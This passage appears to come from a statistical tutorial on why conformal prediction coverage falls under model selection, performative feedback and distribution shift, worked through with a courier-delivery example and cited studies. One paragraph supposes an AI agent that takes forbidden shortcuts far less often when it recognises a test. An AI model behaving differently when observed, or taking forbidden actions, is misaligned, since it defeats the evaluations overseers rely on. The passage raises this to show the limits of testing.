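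These differences can change which model the team promotes, because they may inflate some models' scores more than others. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compares six models on data that a Canadian coast guard ship recorded once a second. A random split puts records from just before or after nearly every test record into the training data, so a model can do well by filling small gaps between records it has already seen. When the test data came from the last fifth of the voyage records instead, the ranking of the two families of models reversed. Under the random split, training and test performance had been close for every model, which would normally suggest that none of them was overfitting.

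*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which draws on 2,047 benchmark datasets, finds that random cross-validation is adequate for typical datasets without temporal structure. In one dataset of clicks on advertisements, letting the same advertisement appear in both the training and test data raised the AUC by only 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For data with a time order, *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* recommends evaluating forward from several cutoff dates and reporting the spread. This would show the courier firm how much its coverage varies between months, as well as the average.

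### Choosing the best of twenty

Selection can lower coverage even if every delivery is independent and the joint distribution never changes. Suppose a team has 20 equally good candidate models, each with normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The team uses the same 99 calibration deliveries to set each candidate's threshold, then promotes the model with the narrowest intervals.

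With 99 calibration deliveries, deployed coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Selecting the candidate with the narrowest intervals picks the one whose calibration errors happened to be smallest, so its deployed coverage is the lowest of the 20. If the candidates' errors are independent, this lowest coverage averages about 84% with 99 calibration deliveries and about 88% with 999. The calibration data don't show the loss, because every candidate's intervals, including the selected one's, contain exactly 90 of the 99 calibration deliveries. Real candidates usually make similar errors on the same delivery, which makes the loss smaller.

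The rank argument fails here because the team used the calibration data to choose the score function. It picked the function that made the calibration scores small, and the next delivery's score had no part in that choice. The calibration scores and the new score are therefore no longer exchangeable, even though the deliveries are.

*Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) quotes a bound from earlier work on how much coverage can be lost when a model is chosen and calibrated on the same i.i.d. cases. With 20 candidates and 999 calibration cases, coverage is at least about 84.7%. The loss in the bound grows very slowly with the number of candidates, so 1,000 candidates would lower the guarantee by only about two more percentage points. The loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of calibration cases. A team can avoid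 it by choosing the model on one part of the data and calibrating it on another, but this leaves fewer cases for each task. The paper instead extends full conformal prediction so that the model is chosen using the hypothetical new case as well, treated in the same way as the old ones.

The final test can have the same problem. Suppose all 20 candidates have a deployed coverage of 88%, and the firm promotes a model only if it reaches 90% coverage on 1,000 test deliveries. Each candidate has about a 3% chance of passing by luck. If the team tests all 20, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes, again assuming independent errors. A candidate that passes would still cover 88% of live deliveries.

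Calibration cases can also lose their validity when a team uses earlier results to choose which ones to keep. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with 40 random numbers between 0 and 1. The procedure first estimates a threshold that keeps the lower half, then uses the survivors to estimate a second threshold that keeps their upper half. A new number should pass both thresholds with probability 1/4, but the actual probability is 10/41, or about 24.4%. The number that sets the first threshold always passes it, whereas a new number may not. This error shrinks as the sample grows. It can be larger when the team also refits the model using the survivors, although such reuse caused no visible loss in one of the paper's inventory simulations, where coverage was 82.0% against a target of 81.8%.

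### Choosing which cases to act on

A firm can choose among cases as well as among models. Suppose that for each order, the model predicts how long each of 20 available couriers would take to deliver it, and the dispatcher picks the courier with the shortest prediction. Suppose also that all 20 would actually take the same time, and that the model's errors for them are independent.

For any one courier, the true time has a 95% chance of being at most 16.4 minutes above the prediction. The chosen courier has the most optimistic of the 20 predictions, so the interval contains the true time only if none of the 20 predictions is too low by more than 16.4 minutes. The probability of this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The model still has 90% coverage over all pairs of orders and couriers, but the firm uses only the pairs with the most optimistic predictions.

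Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss this as selective coverage, with the example of choosing promising cases for follow-up study. The remedy is to calibrate on cases selected in the same way as the new one. The courier firm would use past deliveries for which the dispatcher had also picked the shortest of 20 predictions. Deliveries from when couriers worked by rota would give a threshold that is much too small.

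### The Promote protocol

Twenty candidates is a small number for an automated research system, which can continuously generate new ones, drop the weak ones and keep evaluating the rest until one passes. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol called Promote for this situation. Its candidates are trading rules, and a rule deserves promotion if it has a positive expected return after costs. This is a different claim from coverage, but repeated selection can undermine it in the same way.

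The protocol counts only returns that arrive after a candidate's exact code and settings are registered. At registration, each candidate receives a share of a fixed testing budget. Its evidence accumulates in an e-process, a running measure that stays valid however often somebody inspects it. The protocol promotes the candidate when its evidence reaches 1/(α × share), where α is the tolerated probability of ever promoting a worthless candidate. With α at 5% and 24 candidates with equal shares, the evidence has to reach 480. Because the shares never add up to more than one, the 5% limit holds for the whole research programme, even if the candidates are correlated or some were prompted by a disappointing result.

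In their main simulation, Benhamou and colleagues randomised the signs of the daily returns in 3,000 artificial histories, so that no rule had any real advantage. Repeated ordinary tests at the 5% level promoted at least one rule in 94.5% of the histories, compared with 0.0% for Promote. The contrast is partly due to the design, because trading costs gave the rules a small expected loss, and a version of the protocol without a shared budget also had a low error rate, at 0.7%.

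In a second simulation, which is more informative about selection, an agent picked candidates for their strong past results, although the expected gain was exactly zero. Repeated ordinary tests led to a false promotion in 93.07% of research programmes, compared with 18.40% for e-processes without a shared budget and 1.77% for Promote. Valid evidence for each candidate separately was therefore not enough to control false promotions when the agent could keep adding candidates.

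This protection makes promotion slow. When Benhamou and colleagues gave a rule an artificial advantage worth 14.4% a year before costs, Promote detected it in about 70% of histories, typically after 2,327 trading days, or more than nine years. Repeated ordinary tests typically took 125 days. On real market data from January 2015 to May 2026, Promote accepted none of the 24 rules.

Benhamou and colleagues also say the certificate does not show that an earlier advantage persists at deployment. Evidence from a favourable period stays in the running total after the advantage has gone, so a rule can pass because of gains that have already stopped. They suggest that authorisations should expire and that each renewal should count as a new candidate with its own share of the budget. The courier firm's certificate has the same limit, even if the firm corrects perfectly for choosing among its models.

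### When the model changes its own cases

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that influence what they predict. For example, if the model predicts that a parcel will arrive late, a dispatcher may send a second courier, so that the parcel arrives well before the predicted interval begins. The influence can also raise coverage, because a courier who sees that the customer expects a parcel within 56 minutes may hurry to arrive by then.

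A useful clinical alert can appear to fail because staff act on it. Suppose a hospital first runs a model silently on 1,000 patients, so nobody acts on its output. The prediction set contains only "deteriorates" for 100 patients and only "stays stable" for the other 900. The model is right about 90 of the first group and 810 of the second, so its coverage is 90%. The hospital then promotes the model, and staff treat every patient it flags. In the next 1,000 similar patients, treatment prevents 60 of the 90 deteriorations that would otherwise have occurred among the flagged patients. If the model is again right about 810 of the unflagged patients, its coverage falls to 84%.

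| Prediction set | Patients | Correct when nobody acts | Correct when staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deteriorates" | 100 | 90 | 30 |
| "Stays stable" | 900 | 810 | 810 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 840 (84%) |

Of the 100 warnings, 70 now look false, but 60 of those were correct, and the patients stayed well because the warnings led to treatment. A more effective treatment would lower the recorded coverage further. Coverage has fallen because the prediction set contains the recorded outcome less often, but the model is as good as before at identifying patients who will deteriorate without treatment. The hospital has to decide which of these two quantities to certify. It cannot measure the second from the log alone, because nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

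In other systems, the model determines which outcomes are recorded, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose the courier firm passes every order with a long predicted time to a contractor that does not report delivery times. As before, the intervals cover 95% of short trips and 70% of long ones. The firm's log contains only short trips, so coverage in the log is 95%, while coverage for all customers is 90%. If coverage of long trips then falls to 50%, total coverage falls to 86%, but coverage in the log stays at 95%. The courier firm's missing outcomes at least exist somewhere, whereas a lender can never learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

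People can also change their features to get a more favorable prediction. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) gives credit scoring and spam filtering as examples. Suppose the courier firm's model predicts longer times for heavier parcels, and some sellers start entering falsely low weights to get their customers an earlier promised time. This lowers the prediction by 10 minutes but doesn't change how long delivery takes. Coverage of these orders is about 74%. If they make up 30% of all orders, total coverage is about 85%.

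Csillag and colleagues model such a person as someone who weighs the benefit of a changed feature against the effort or expense of changing it. Their method gives every calibration case the worst score that any change in a plausible set could produce, then picks the threshold in the usual way. If sellers can lower a prediction by up to 10 minutes, the threshold rises from 16.4 to about 23.4 minutes. The guarantee requires the set to include the changes people actually make, though it weakens gradually if the set comes close to including them. It also assumes that changing the feature does not change the outcome, so it would apply to the sellers' false weights but not to the treated patients.

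A further problem is that an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an AI agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of live tasks, but in only 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of test tasks, it will take the shortcut in 2.8% of them (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 2.8% more precisely. The result applies to live use only if the agent cannot tell test tasks from live ones, however realistic the tests look to the people who wrote them.

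### Are these just distribution shifts?

Of these cases, the ones caused by the model's own effects can mostly be treated as further examples of the shifts in the previous section. The hospital's treatment is a concept shift, since patients with the same features now have different outcomes. The sellers' false weights change both the features and the relation between features and delivery times. In both examples, live coverage is still the share of live scores below the threshold.

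The description leaves out that the new law depends on the model, which matters for any attempt at repair. If the hospital retrains the model on its log, the model will learn that only 30 in 100 flagged patients deteriorate, and may stop flagging such patients. Staff will then stop treating them, and 90 in 100 will deteriorate again. An ordinary concept shift, such as the parking rule, does not reverse when the firm updates its model.

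Selective labels sometimes amount to a covariate shift. If a lender accepts applicants using only their recorded features, accepted and rejected applicants with the same features have the same chance of repaying. The lender can then correct for the selection by reweighting its data, provided it accepts some applicants of every kind. But a loan officer may also rely on unrecorded impressions from an interview. Accepted applicants are then likely to be better risks than rejected ones with identical records, and reweighting by recorded features cannot correct for the difference.

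Dependence is harder to describe as a shift. In the depot example, suppose the firm picks its calibration depot at random, and the new delivery comes from another depot picked at random. Before anyone knows which depots they are, each calibration delivery has the same joint distribution as the new one, with normal errors and a standard deviation of 10 minutes, so there is no shift between individual cases. Yet coverage, averaged over the choice of both depots, is about 87%, because the calibration deliveries share a depot and the new delivery comes from a different one. Once the firm knows the depots, it can compare their distributions and call the difference a shift, which is useful if it wants to recalibrate for a particular depot.

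In the case of the choice among 20 models, coverage is about 84% even though the calibration and live deliveries are independent draws from the same unchanging distribution. A monitor that compared the features and outcomes of old and new deliveries would correctly report no difference, however much data it had.

Violating exchangeability does not always reduce coverage, though. Barber and colleagues give an example in which the features all have the same distribution, but each case's feature is correlated with the one before it. Swapping the newest case with an older one clearly changes the joint distribution of the data, because it disrupts the correlation between neighbouring cases. But the model's errors hardly depend on the features, so the swap barely changes the joint distribution of the scores, and the possible loss of coverage is small.

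## How far coverage falls for a given change

The loss is easiest to calculate when live deliveries are independent draws from one new distribution and the firm keeps its old model and threshold. Coverage is then the probability that a live score is at most the old threshold q. If F is the distribution function of the calibration scores and G is that of the live scores, then

live coverage = G(q).

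Coverage was F(q) at promotion, so the change has lowered it by F(q) − G(q), the vertical distance between the two curves at q. The full coverage gap also includes any chance error from calibration, 0.90 − F(q). The examples below use the ideal threshold of 16.4 minutes, where F(q) is exactly 90%, so the drop equals the full gap.

### Wider errors and late deliveries

Suppose the live errors are still normal, with mean b and standard deviation σ, where a positive b means that deliveries arrive later than predicted. The score is the absolute error, so coverage is the probability that the error lies between −q and q:

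G(q) = Φ((q − b)/σ) − Φ((−q − b)/σ),

where Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable. At validation, b was 0 and σ was 10 minutes. If σ rises to 15, the interval extends only 16.4/15, or about 1.1, standard deviations either side of the prediction, and coverage is about 73%.

| Live errors | Coverage | Misses per 1,000 deliveries | Late misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at validation | 90% | 100 | 50 |
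| Standard deviation 11 min | 87% | 135 | 67 |
| Standard deviation 15 min | 73% | 273 | 136 |
| Standard deviation 20 min | 59% | 411 | 205 |
| 5 min late on average | 86% | 142 | 126 |
| 10 min late on average | 74% | 264 | 260 |
| 10 min late, standard deviation 15 min | 63% | 373 | 334 |

A small delay reduces coverage very little. If deliveries are one minute late on average, coverage falls by less than 0.2 points, because the interval misses more late deliveries but fewer early ones. This offset disappears as the delay grows, since soon almost no early deliveries fall outside the interval. A wider spread adds misses on both sides from the start, and each 1% increase in the standard deviation initially lowers coverage by about a third of a point.

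The results also depend on the threshold the firm happened to get. With 999 calibration deliveries, the threshold usually lies between 15.6 and 17.4 minutes. If the standard deviation then rises to 20 minutes, a threshold in that range gives coverage between 56% and 62%.

### Current and cumulative coverage

If the standard deviation grows by 1% a week, it reaches 16.8 minutes after 52 weeks. Current coverage, measured only on that week's deliveries, is then about 67%. Cumulative coverage, the share of all deliveries since promotion whose interval contained the true time, is still about 79%, assuming the same number of deliveries each week.

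The cumulative figure is higher because it includes the early weeks, when coverage was better. When coverage falls at a roughly steady rate, the cumulative loss is about half the current loss. A tolerance of two points sets the limit at 88%, and current coverage drops below that in week 6, but cumulative coverage doesn't until week 11. At the end of the year, average coverage over the last four weeks would be 68%, close to the current value.

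The longer a model has had good coverage, the more slowly its cumulative coverage reacts to a sudden change. If coverage stays at 90% for a year and then drops to 59%, cumulative coverage takes about four weeks to fall below 88%. After three years at 90%, it takes about eleven weeks.

In a simulation by Barber and colleagues, the coefficients of a linear relation between features and outcome changed slightly at each of 2,000 steps. Coverage declined gradually even though they refitted the model at every step using all earlier cases. It averaged 83.8% against a 90% target, so it was below 83.8% by the end.

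### Total variation distance and the swap theorem

The calculations so far require the live score distribution. If it is unknown, the loss of coverage can still be bounded using some information about how much the distribution has changed. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Coverage is the probability of one such event, that the score is at most q, so it cannot fall by more than the total variation distance between the calibration and live score distributions. Correia and Louizos give the same bound for coverage averaged over calibration samples.

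When the standard deviation rises from 10 to 20 minutes, the distance is 0.323. The event that best separates the two distributions is an absolute error of at most 13.6 minutes, whose probability falls from 82.6% to 50.3%. The actual coverage gap is 0.311, close to the bound.

This simple bound assumes that all the calibration scores come from one distribution and that the live score is independent of them. Barber and colleagues prove a more general result that requires no assumption about the joint distribution of the cases. For a fixed model and ordinary split conformal prediction, it is

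coverage gap ≤ [d(R(Z), R(Z¹)) + … + d(R(Z), R(Zⁿ))] / (n + 1).

Here Z is the sequence of n calibration cases followed by the live case, and Zⁱ is the same sequence after the live case and the i-th calibration case have swapped places. R converts a sequence of cases into the corresponding sequence of scores, and d is the total variation distance. If the cases are exchangeable, a swap does not change their joint distribution, so every term is zero. (A version with unequal weights lets a firm give more influence to recent cases.)

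Their lemma simplifies the terms when the cases are independent. If dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of the i-th calibration score and that of the live score, then

d(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)) ≤ 2dᵢ − dᵢ².

Two distributions at distance dᵢ can be sampled together so that the draws are equal with probability 1 − dᵢ. A swap changes two entries of the sequence. If the versions of each entry before and after the swap are sampled this way, independently of the other entry, both entries match with probability (1 − dᵢ)². The distance between the sequences is therefore at most 1 − (1 − dᵢ)² = 2dᵢ − dᵢ².

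For the 10-to-20-minute change, the lemma gives 2 × 0.323 − 0.323², or about 0.54, so the guaranteed coverage is only 36%, while actual coverage is 59%. Both the lemma and the theorem contribute to this gap. The best way to tell the original sequence from the swapped one is to check which of the two scores is larger. The live score is larger than a given calibration score with probability 70.5%, and after the swap the entry in the live position is larger with probability 29.5%. The exact distance is the difference between these probabilities, about 0.41, so the theorem without the lemma guarantees 49%.

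*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) improves on the lemma for independent continuous scores when all the calibration scores share one distribution. Its bound has no factor of two and again gives 0.323 here. The paper also sharpens the general theorem by comparing the original score sequence with an average over all the swapped sequences, instead of averaging its separate distances from them.

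The theorem is useful even when the full sequence is far from exchangeable. In one of Barber and colleagues' examples, each outcome is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 alternates between slightly below and slightly above one half. If the probabilities are 49% and 51%, the bound on the coverage gap is only four percentage points. Yet in a long enough sequence the alternation is almost certain to be detectable, so the distance from any exchangeable sequence is close to 1, the maximum. The bound stays small because swapping two cases leaves most of the pattern in place, whereas a complete shuffle destroys it.

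It is impossible to tell from any of these distances alone whether coverage has fallen or risen. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 minutes when the firm calibrates and later falls to 10. The distance is again 0.323, but the threshold in this case is 32.9 minutes and live coverage is 99.9%. Barber and colleagues prove a matching limit on excess coverage and note that predicting whether coverage will fall or rise requires further assumptions.

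### Why the bounds use scores

The total variation distance between raw cases is also a valid bound, since applying the same function to two sets of data cannot increase it. But raw cases contain many details that do not affect coverage, so the bound can be far too large.

The furniture contract, for example, lowered coverage by 10 points. The total variation distance between the old and new raw cases is 0.40, because the share of long trips rose by 40 points. If errors are normally distributed within each kind of trip, the distance between the score distributions is only about 0.12. The two distances differ even more in the harmless version of the move to the app, where the raw distance is at least 0.80 and the score distance is zero.

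Dependence can have the same effect. In Barber and colleagues' example of correlated features, a swap changes the raw data but hardly affects the scores. With a linear model and normal errors, the distance between the swapped and original score sequences is at most proportional to p/√(n + 1 − p), where p is the number of features, provided the covariance of the features stays well behaved. This bound is close to zero with a few features and many thousands of cases.

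### Kolmogorov distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event, including events that no threshold could produce. The Kolmogorov distance uses only events of the form "the score is at most t", so it never exceeds the total variation distance. It equals the largest vertical distance between the two distribution functions. The two distances are equal in the 10-to-20-minute case because the density curves cross only once.

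The total variation and Kolmogorov distances can also differ greatly. Suppose the calibration log rounds every error to the nearest minute, but the live system records errors exactly. The rounded scores are always whole numbers and the exact ones almost never are, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound based on it is useless. But the Kolmogorov distance is only about 0.04, and live coverage is about 89%. Paul and Kuchibhotla give a similar example, with evenly spaced fixed calibration scores and a uniformly distributed live score. The earlier bound for independent scores approaches 2 in that example, even though a coverage gap cannot exceed 1. Paul and Kuchibhotla use the Kolmogorov distance and a slightly higher threshold to guarantee coverage that approaches 90% as the calibration set grows.

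The Kolmogorov distance is also the largest coverage loss at any target. For the same doubling of the standard deviation, the loss varies with the target as follows.

| Coverage target | Threshold | Coverage after the change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7 min | 26% | 24 points |
| 80% | 12.8 min | 48% | 32 points |
| 90% | 16.4 min | 59% | 31 points |
| 99% | 25.8 min | 80% | 19 points |

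The bound of 0.323 was close to the actual loss at the 90% target because the loss is largest at a target of about 83%. At 99% the bound is much looser, allowing coverage as low as 67%. But the miss rate still increases most in relative terms at 99%, from 1% to about 20%, while at 90% it rises about fourfold.

*A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov distance to compare the score distribution of cases with particular features to that of all cases. As the calibration set grows, the largest gap between actual and target coverage for those cases, across all targets, converges to this distance, so no smaller number could bound the gap for every target.

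The same measure can separate differences between groups from changes over time. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) considers models that move from one hospital to another, with patients grouped by which data are missing from their records. One distance compares a group's calibration scores with the pooled calibration scores, and another compares the group's scores before and after the move. Neither pooling the groups nor calibrating each one separately controls the second distance. In the courier example, a separate threshold for rural orders corrects their 70% coverage at promotion, but it doesn't protect that coverage if rural deliveries later become less predictable.

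### Optimal transport bounds

For scores, optimal transport pairs the smallest old score with the smallest new one, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average difference within these pairs. Unlike total variation, it depends on how far each score moves. When the standard deviation rises from 10 to 20 minutes, the average absolute error rises from about 8 to 16 minutes and the 1-Wasserstein distance is about 8 minutes.

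Correia and Louizos use this distance to bound the total coverage gap, the absolute gap averaged over all targets from 0 to 100%. Their bound is the distance multiplied by the highest density of the calibration scores. In the example, that density is about 0.08 per minute, so the bound is 0.64, while the actual gap is 0.205. They also give a tighter bound, the vertical distance between the two distribution functions averaged over the calibration scores. In the example, this bound equals the actual gap because every live coverage figure is below its target.

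But 0.205 is less than the 0.311 lost at the 90% target. A firm's certificate concerns only one target, so a small average gap does not limit the firm's own loss of coverage.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* gives a bound on coverage loss that does apply to a single target. The bound is the highest density of the scores multiplied by the furthest any score can move. If every delivery takes five minutes longer, no absolute error changes by more than five minutes, so the bound is 0.08 × 5 = 0.40. Coverage actually falls by 0.04. The bound is loose because it uses the peak density of 0.08 per minute, which occurs at an error of zero, while the density near the threshold is only about 0.02. It also doesn't count the early misses that a delay prevents.

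*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of change. It lets a share ρ of cases change arbitrarily and the rest move by at most a distance ε. It also shows how to translate such a shift in features and outcomes into a shift in the scores alone. When ε is measured in minutes of score, the lowest possible coverage is F(q − ε) − ρ, because outside the share ρ, a live score can exceed q only if its old counterpart was above q − ε. If at most 5% of deliveries change arbitrarily and the other scores move by at most three minutes, coverage is at least 77%.

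### Using the bounds without live outcomes

The firm cannot calculate any of these distances when it most needs them, because a live score requires the true delivery time. Correia and Louizos themselves say that estimating the total variation distance without knowing the densities is impractical. Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical utility of such corrected guarantees in conformal prediction debatable.

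Once outcomes arrive, the firm can measure coverage better by counting its misses directly than by using a bound. With 1,000 independent live outcomes, the count gives current coverage to within about three percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. The sample version of Correia and Louizos's bound adds an allowance for sampling error in each of the two sets of scores. With 1,000 scores in each set, the two allowances total about 8.6 points at 90% confidence.

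If the shift is purely a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of outcomes given the features hasn't changed, the distance between the old and new joint distributions equals the distance between the old and new feature distributions. The firm could then calculate the 0.40 for the furniture contract from features alone, without waiting for any deliveries. The same calculation gives zero for the parking rule, which changed no features but lowered coverage to 74%. The firm can't tell from the features alone whether the covariate shift assumption holds.

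Classification provides a little more information because the true class must be one of a known list. For each unlabelled live case, Correia and Louizos calculate the score of every class and use the lowest and highest as limits on the true class's score. At a fixed threshold, coverage must lie between the share of prediction sets that contain every class and the share that contain at least one. If 10% of the parcel model's sets contain both "intact" and "damaged" and the rest contain one class, coverage is between 10% and 100%. They report that their bound for a single target is loose and of limited practical use unless the limits are close to the true score distribution.

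Drawing one label at random from all the classes and another from the model's own probabilities gives narrower limits. In experiments, these limits usually contained the true score distribution, but they are not guaranteed to. If the model has become overconfident, the scores for labels drawn from its own probabilities could look too good.

The bounds are more useful when a firm knows which cases a change can affect. Suppose a firm moves a random 5% of its orders to a new courier platform and changes nothing else. The total variation distance is at most 0.05, so coverage is at least 85%, however badly the intervals perform on the new platform. Or suppose 50 of the 999 calibration deliveries predate a new warehouse, the others come from the same distribution as the live deliveries, and all deliveries are independent. Barber and colleagues' theorem then limits the coverage gap to 50/1,000,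 or five percentage points, because each old case can contribute at most 1 to the sum. Both calculations can be done without live outcomes, but they assume that the other deliveries are unaffected.

Small changes can add up under gradual drift. Suppose the deliveries are independent, and the distance between a calibration case and the live case is at most 1/10,000 for each delivery separating them. With 999 equally weighted calibration cases, the theorem then bounds the coverage gap at about ten points. Barber and colleagues suggest that qualitative knowledge, such as knowing that drift is gradual, is often enough to choose a method, even if nobody knows the exact rate.

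A firm can also plan for a shift of an assumed size. To keep 90% coverage under the assumptions in the Lévy-Prokhorov example, it would add three minutes to the 95% quantile of the calibration scores, 19.6 minutes, for a threshold of 22.6. This guarantee holds on average over calibration samples. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also gives a stronger guarantee, which holds for the deployed threshold with a stated confidence. It assumes a limit on how far any score can move and adds two margins to the calibration quantile, one for that movement and one for sampling error. In both cases the firm has to choose the size of the shift, and if the actual shift is larger, coverage can fall below 90% despite the wider intervals. Barber and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for their theorem, since no method can guarantee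 coverage without further assumptions when a live case comes from a distribution completely unlike the earlier data.

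## Losses of coverage that have been measured

Most of the losses described so far were calculated for an imaginary courier firm. Several researchers have measured how much coverage prediction sets lose when real data change. They used stored cases with known outcomes, and each chose some of them to stand in for live cases. The measured loss depends largely on that choice. For example, data from a later month at the same source are a much milder test than data from a hospital on another continent.

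### Eight supply-chain tasks during COVID-19

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) measured coverage on eight tasks from one set of supply-chain records. In each task, a model predicts one field of a sales order, such as the payment terms or the shipping point, by choosing among 13 to 459 classes, depending on the task. Lee trained the models on orders from before February 2020 and calibrated them for 90% coverage on the first half of the orders from February to July 2020. Lee then measured validation coverage on the second half of those orders and test coverage on orders after July 2020, and repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds.

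| Predicted field | Classes | Top feature's share | Validation coverage | Test coverage | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 54.2% | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 50.7% | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
| Sales group | 459 | 47.3% | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 48.8% | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Trade terms (single item) | 13 | 28.9% | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
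| Plant | 35 | 23.9% | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
| Trade terms (whole order) | 13 | 23.7% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |
| Sales office | 25 | 42.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

The drops are measured from validation coverage, not from 90%. Three tasks lost most of their coverage, four lost between 8 and 19 percentage points, and the sales office task lost almost none. The courier model's coverage would fall as low as the payment-terms model's if every parcel arrived about 27 minutes later than predicted. It would fall to the plant model's 81.4% with a much smaller change, if the standard deviation of delivery errors rose from 10 to about 12.4 minutes.

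Coverage for sales group was already below its target at validation. Lee attributes this to the large number of classes, but the coverage proof holds for any number of classes. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, given 35,737 calibration orders. Drift between February and July seems a better one, since Lee calibrated on the earlier half of the validation period and measured coverage on the later half.

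Coverage loss also varied widely between models that differed only in their random seed, which the averages don't show. For shipping point, average test coverage was 72.7% but the median was 89.9%, so most of the 50 models kept their coverage while a minority lost nearly all of it. Lee's confidence intervals imply a standard deviation between seeds of about one point at validation and about 36 points afterwards. Lee found no sign that the seeds with better validation coverage kept more of it later. A team that trained one of these models and measured about 91% coverage on held-out orders could not have known whether the model would keep it.

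### Reliance on a single feature

To explain why some tasks had much larger drops than others, Lee measured how much each model relied on its most important feature, using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from individual features. The third column of the table gives the top feature's share of the total. Tasks with a high share generally had the largest drops. The rank correlation between share and drop is 0.83, where 1 would mean that the tasks rank in the same order on both.

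A small example shows why reliance on the top feature could matter. Suppose a model's probability for each class is a weighted average of two estimates, one from the top feature and one from all the others. The other features give the true class 80%, but the top feature has become misleading and gives one wrong class 100%. If the top feature has a weight of 54%, the true class gets 37% and the wrong class gets 54%. If the weight is 24%, the true class gets 61% and still ranks first.

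Lee's score for a class is the sum of the model's probabilities from the most likely class down to that class. The true class scores about 0.91 in the first case and 0.61 in the second, so a threshold of 0.85 would exclude it only in the first. Lee proves a general result of this kind, but calls the assumption that probabilities combine in this way an idealisation.

Relying on one feature does harm only if that feature becomes misleading. For shipping condition and sales group, the top feature was the sales document number, and the training and test orders shared almost no document numbers. The sales-office model relied on the sales organisation, and 61% of that feature's values appeared in both the training and test periods.

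This explanation has gaps. Document numbers are new in every period, including the one Lee used for calibration. When Lee trained on 2018, calibrated on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second half, all before the pandemic, no task lost more than two points. The document numbers in late 2019 were presumably just as new, so something else must have changed in 2020. The evidence that the sales organisation was stable is also mixed, because another of Lee's tables shows no overlap between its training and test values.

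Lee describes the failing models as confidently wrong, yet reports that accuracy on shipping condition rose by 11.9 points between validation and test. Some of the 71.6-point drop in coverage on this task may come from correct predictions that had become too confident for the old threshold. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 98%, that class gets a score of 0.98. With a threshold of 0.95, the class is left out and the prediction set is empty, unless the software always keeps the most likely class. In one run, the average score on this task rose from 0.54 to 0.98. Empty sets still count as misses, but counting them separately would show how many of the predictions were actually wrong.

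Eight tasks are also a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.30 to 1.00. The number of classes has a correlation of 0.74 with the drop. After Lee adjusted for it, the correlation between reliance and the drop was 0.63 and no longer statistically significant. The tasks use records from one source over the same months, so they are not eight independent trials of a disruption's effect.

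Lee then added eight datasets from other fields, which gave a correlation of 0.85 over 16 tasks. But four of the eight had no real shift, and only one of the eight combined high reliance with a collapse in coverage. In that one, a dataset of forest types, coverage fell by 81.8 points when the model was used in a different area. On a dataset of network attacks, coverage fell by 15.9 points on average despite low reliance. Lee excluded a ninth dataset because it has only three classes, which limits how prediction sets can fail. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.65.

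The pattern also depends on the type of model. The figures above are for LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. With random forests, which build trees separately and average them, the correlation was only 0.30. On payment terms, LightGBM lost 77 points and a random forest lost 14, while CatBoost, another sequential method, gained 5. On shipping point, CatBoost lost 62 points and LightGBM lost 18.5. The figures for methods other than LightGBM are rough because they come from single runs, but they suggest that the same disruption can greatly reduce one model's coverage while barely affecting another's.

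### What the standard shift tests found

Lee also applied three standard checks for a change in the data. The first trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones, the second compares the two samples with a kernel test, and the third, the population stability index (PSI), compares how often values fall in each of several bins. All three detected a shift on all eight tasks, but their results had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage.

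Lee counts any PSI above 0.002 as a shift, whereas the conventional threshold for a significant change is 0.1, so a registered shift in PSI means very little. The other two results are clearer, and the classifier distinguished the two periods more than 99.9% of the time.

The correlation is low at least partly because five of the tasks predict different fields of the same orders, and Lee lists one common set of features for them. A test that uses only those features must give the same result for all five, although their losses ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points. The figure of 0.19 is also imprecise because there are only eight tasks, but more data would not help such a test distinguish between tasks with identical features.

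### Electricity transfers

In an early demonstration on real records, Barber and colleagues measured 85.2% coverage against a 90% target when they kept electricity data in time order. Their model predicted electricity transfers between two states from the price and demand in each. They used only records from 9 a.m. to noon to limit variation within the day.

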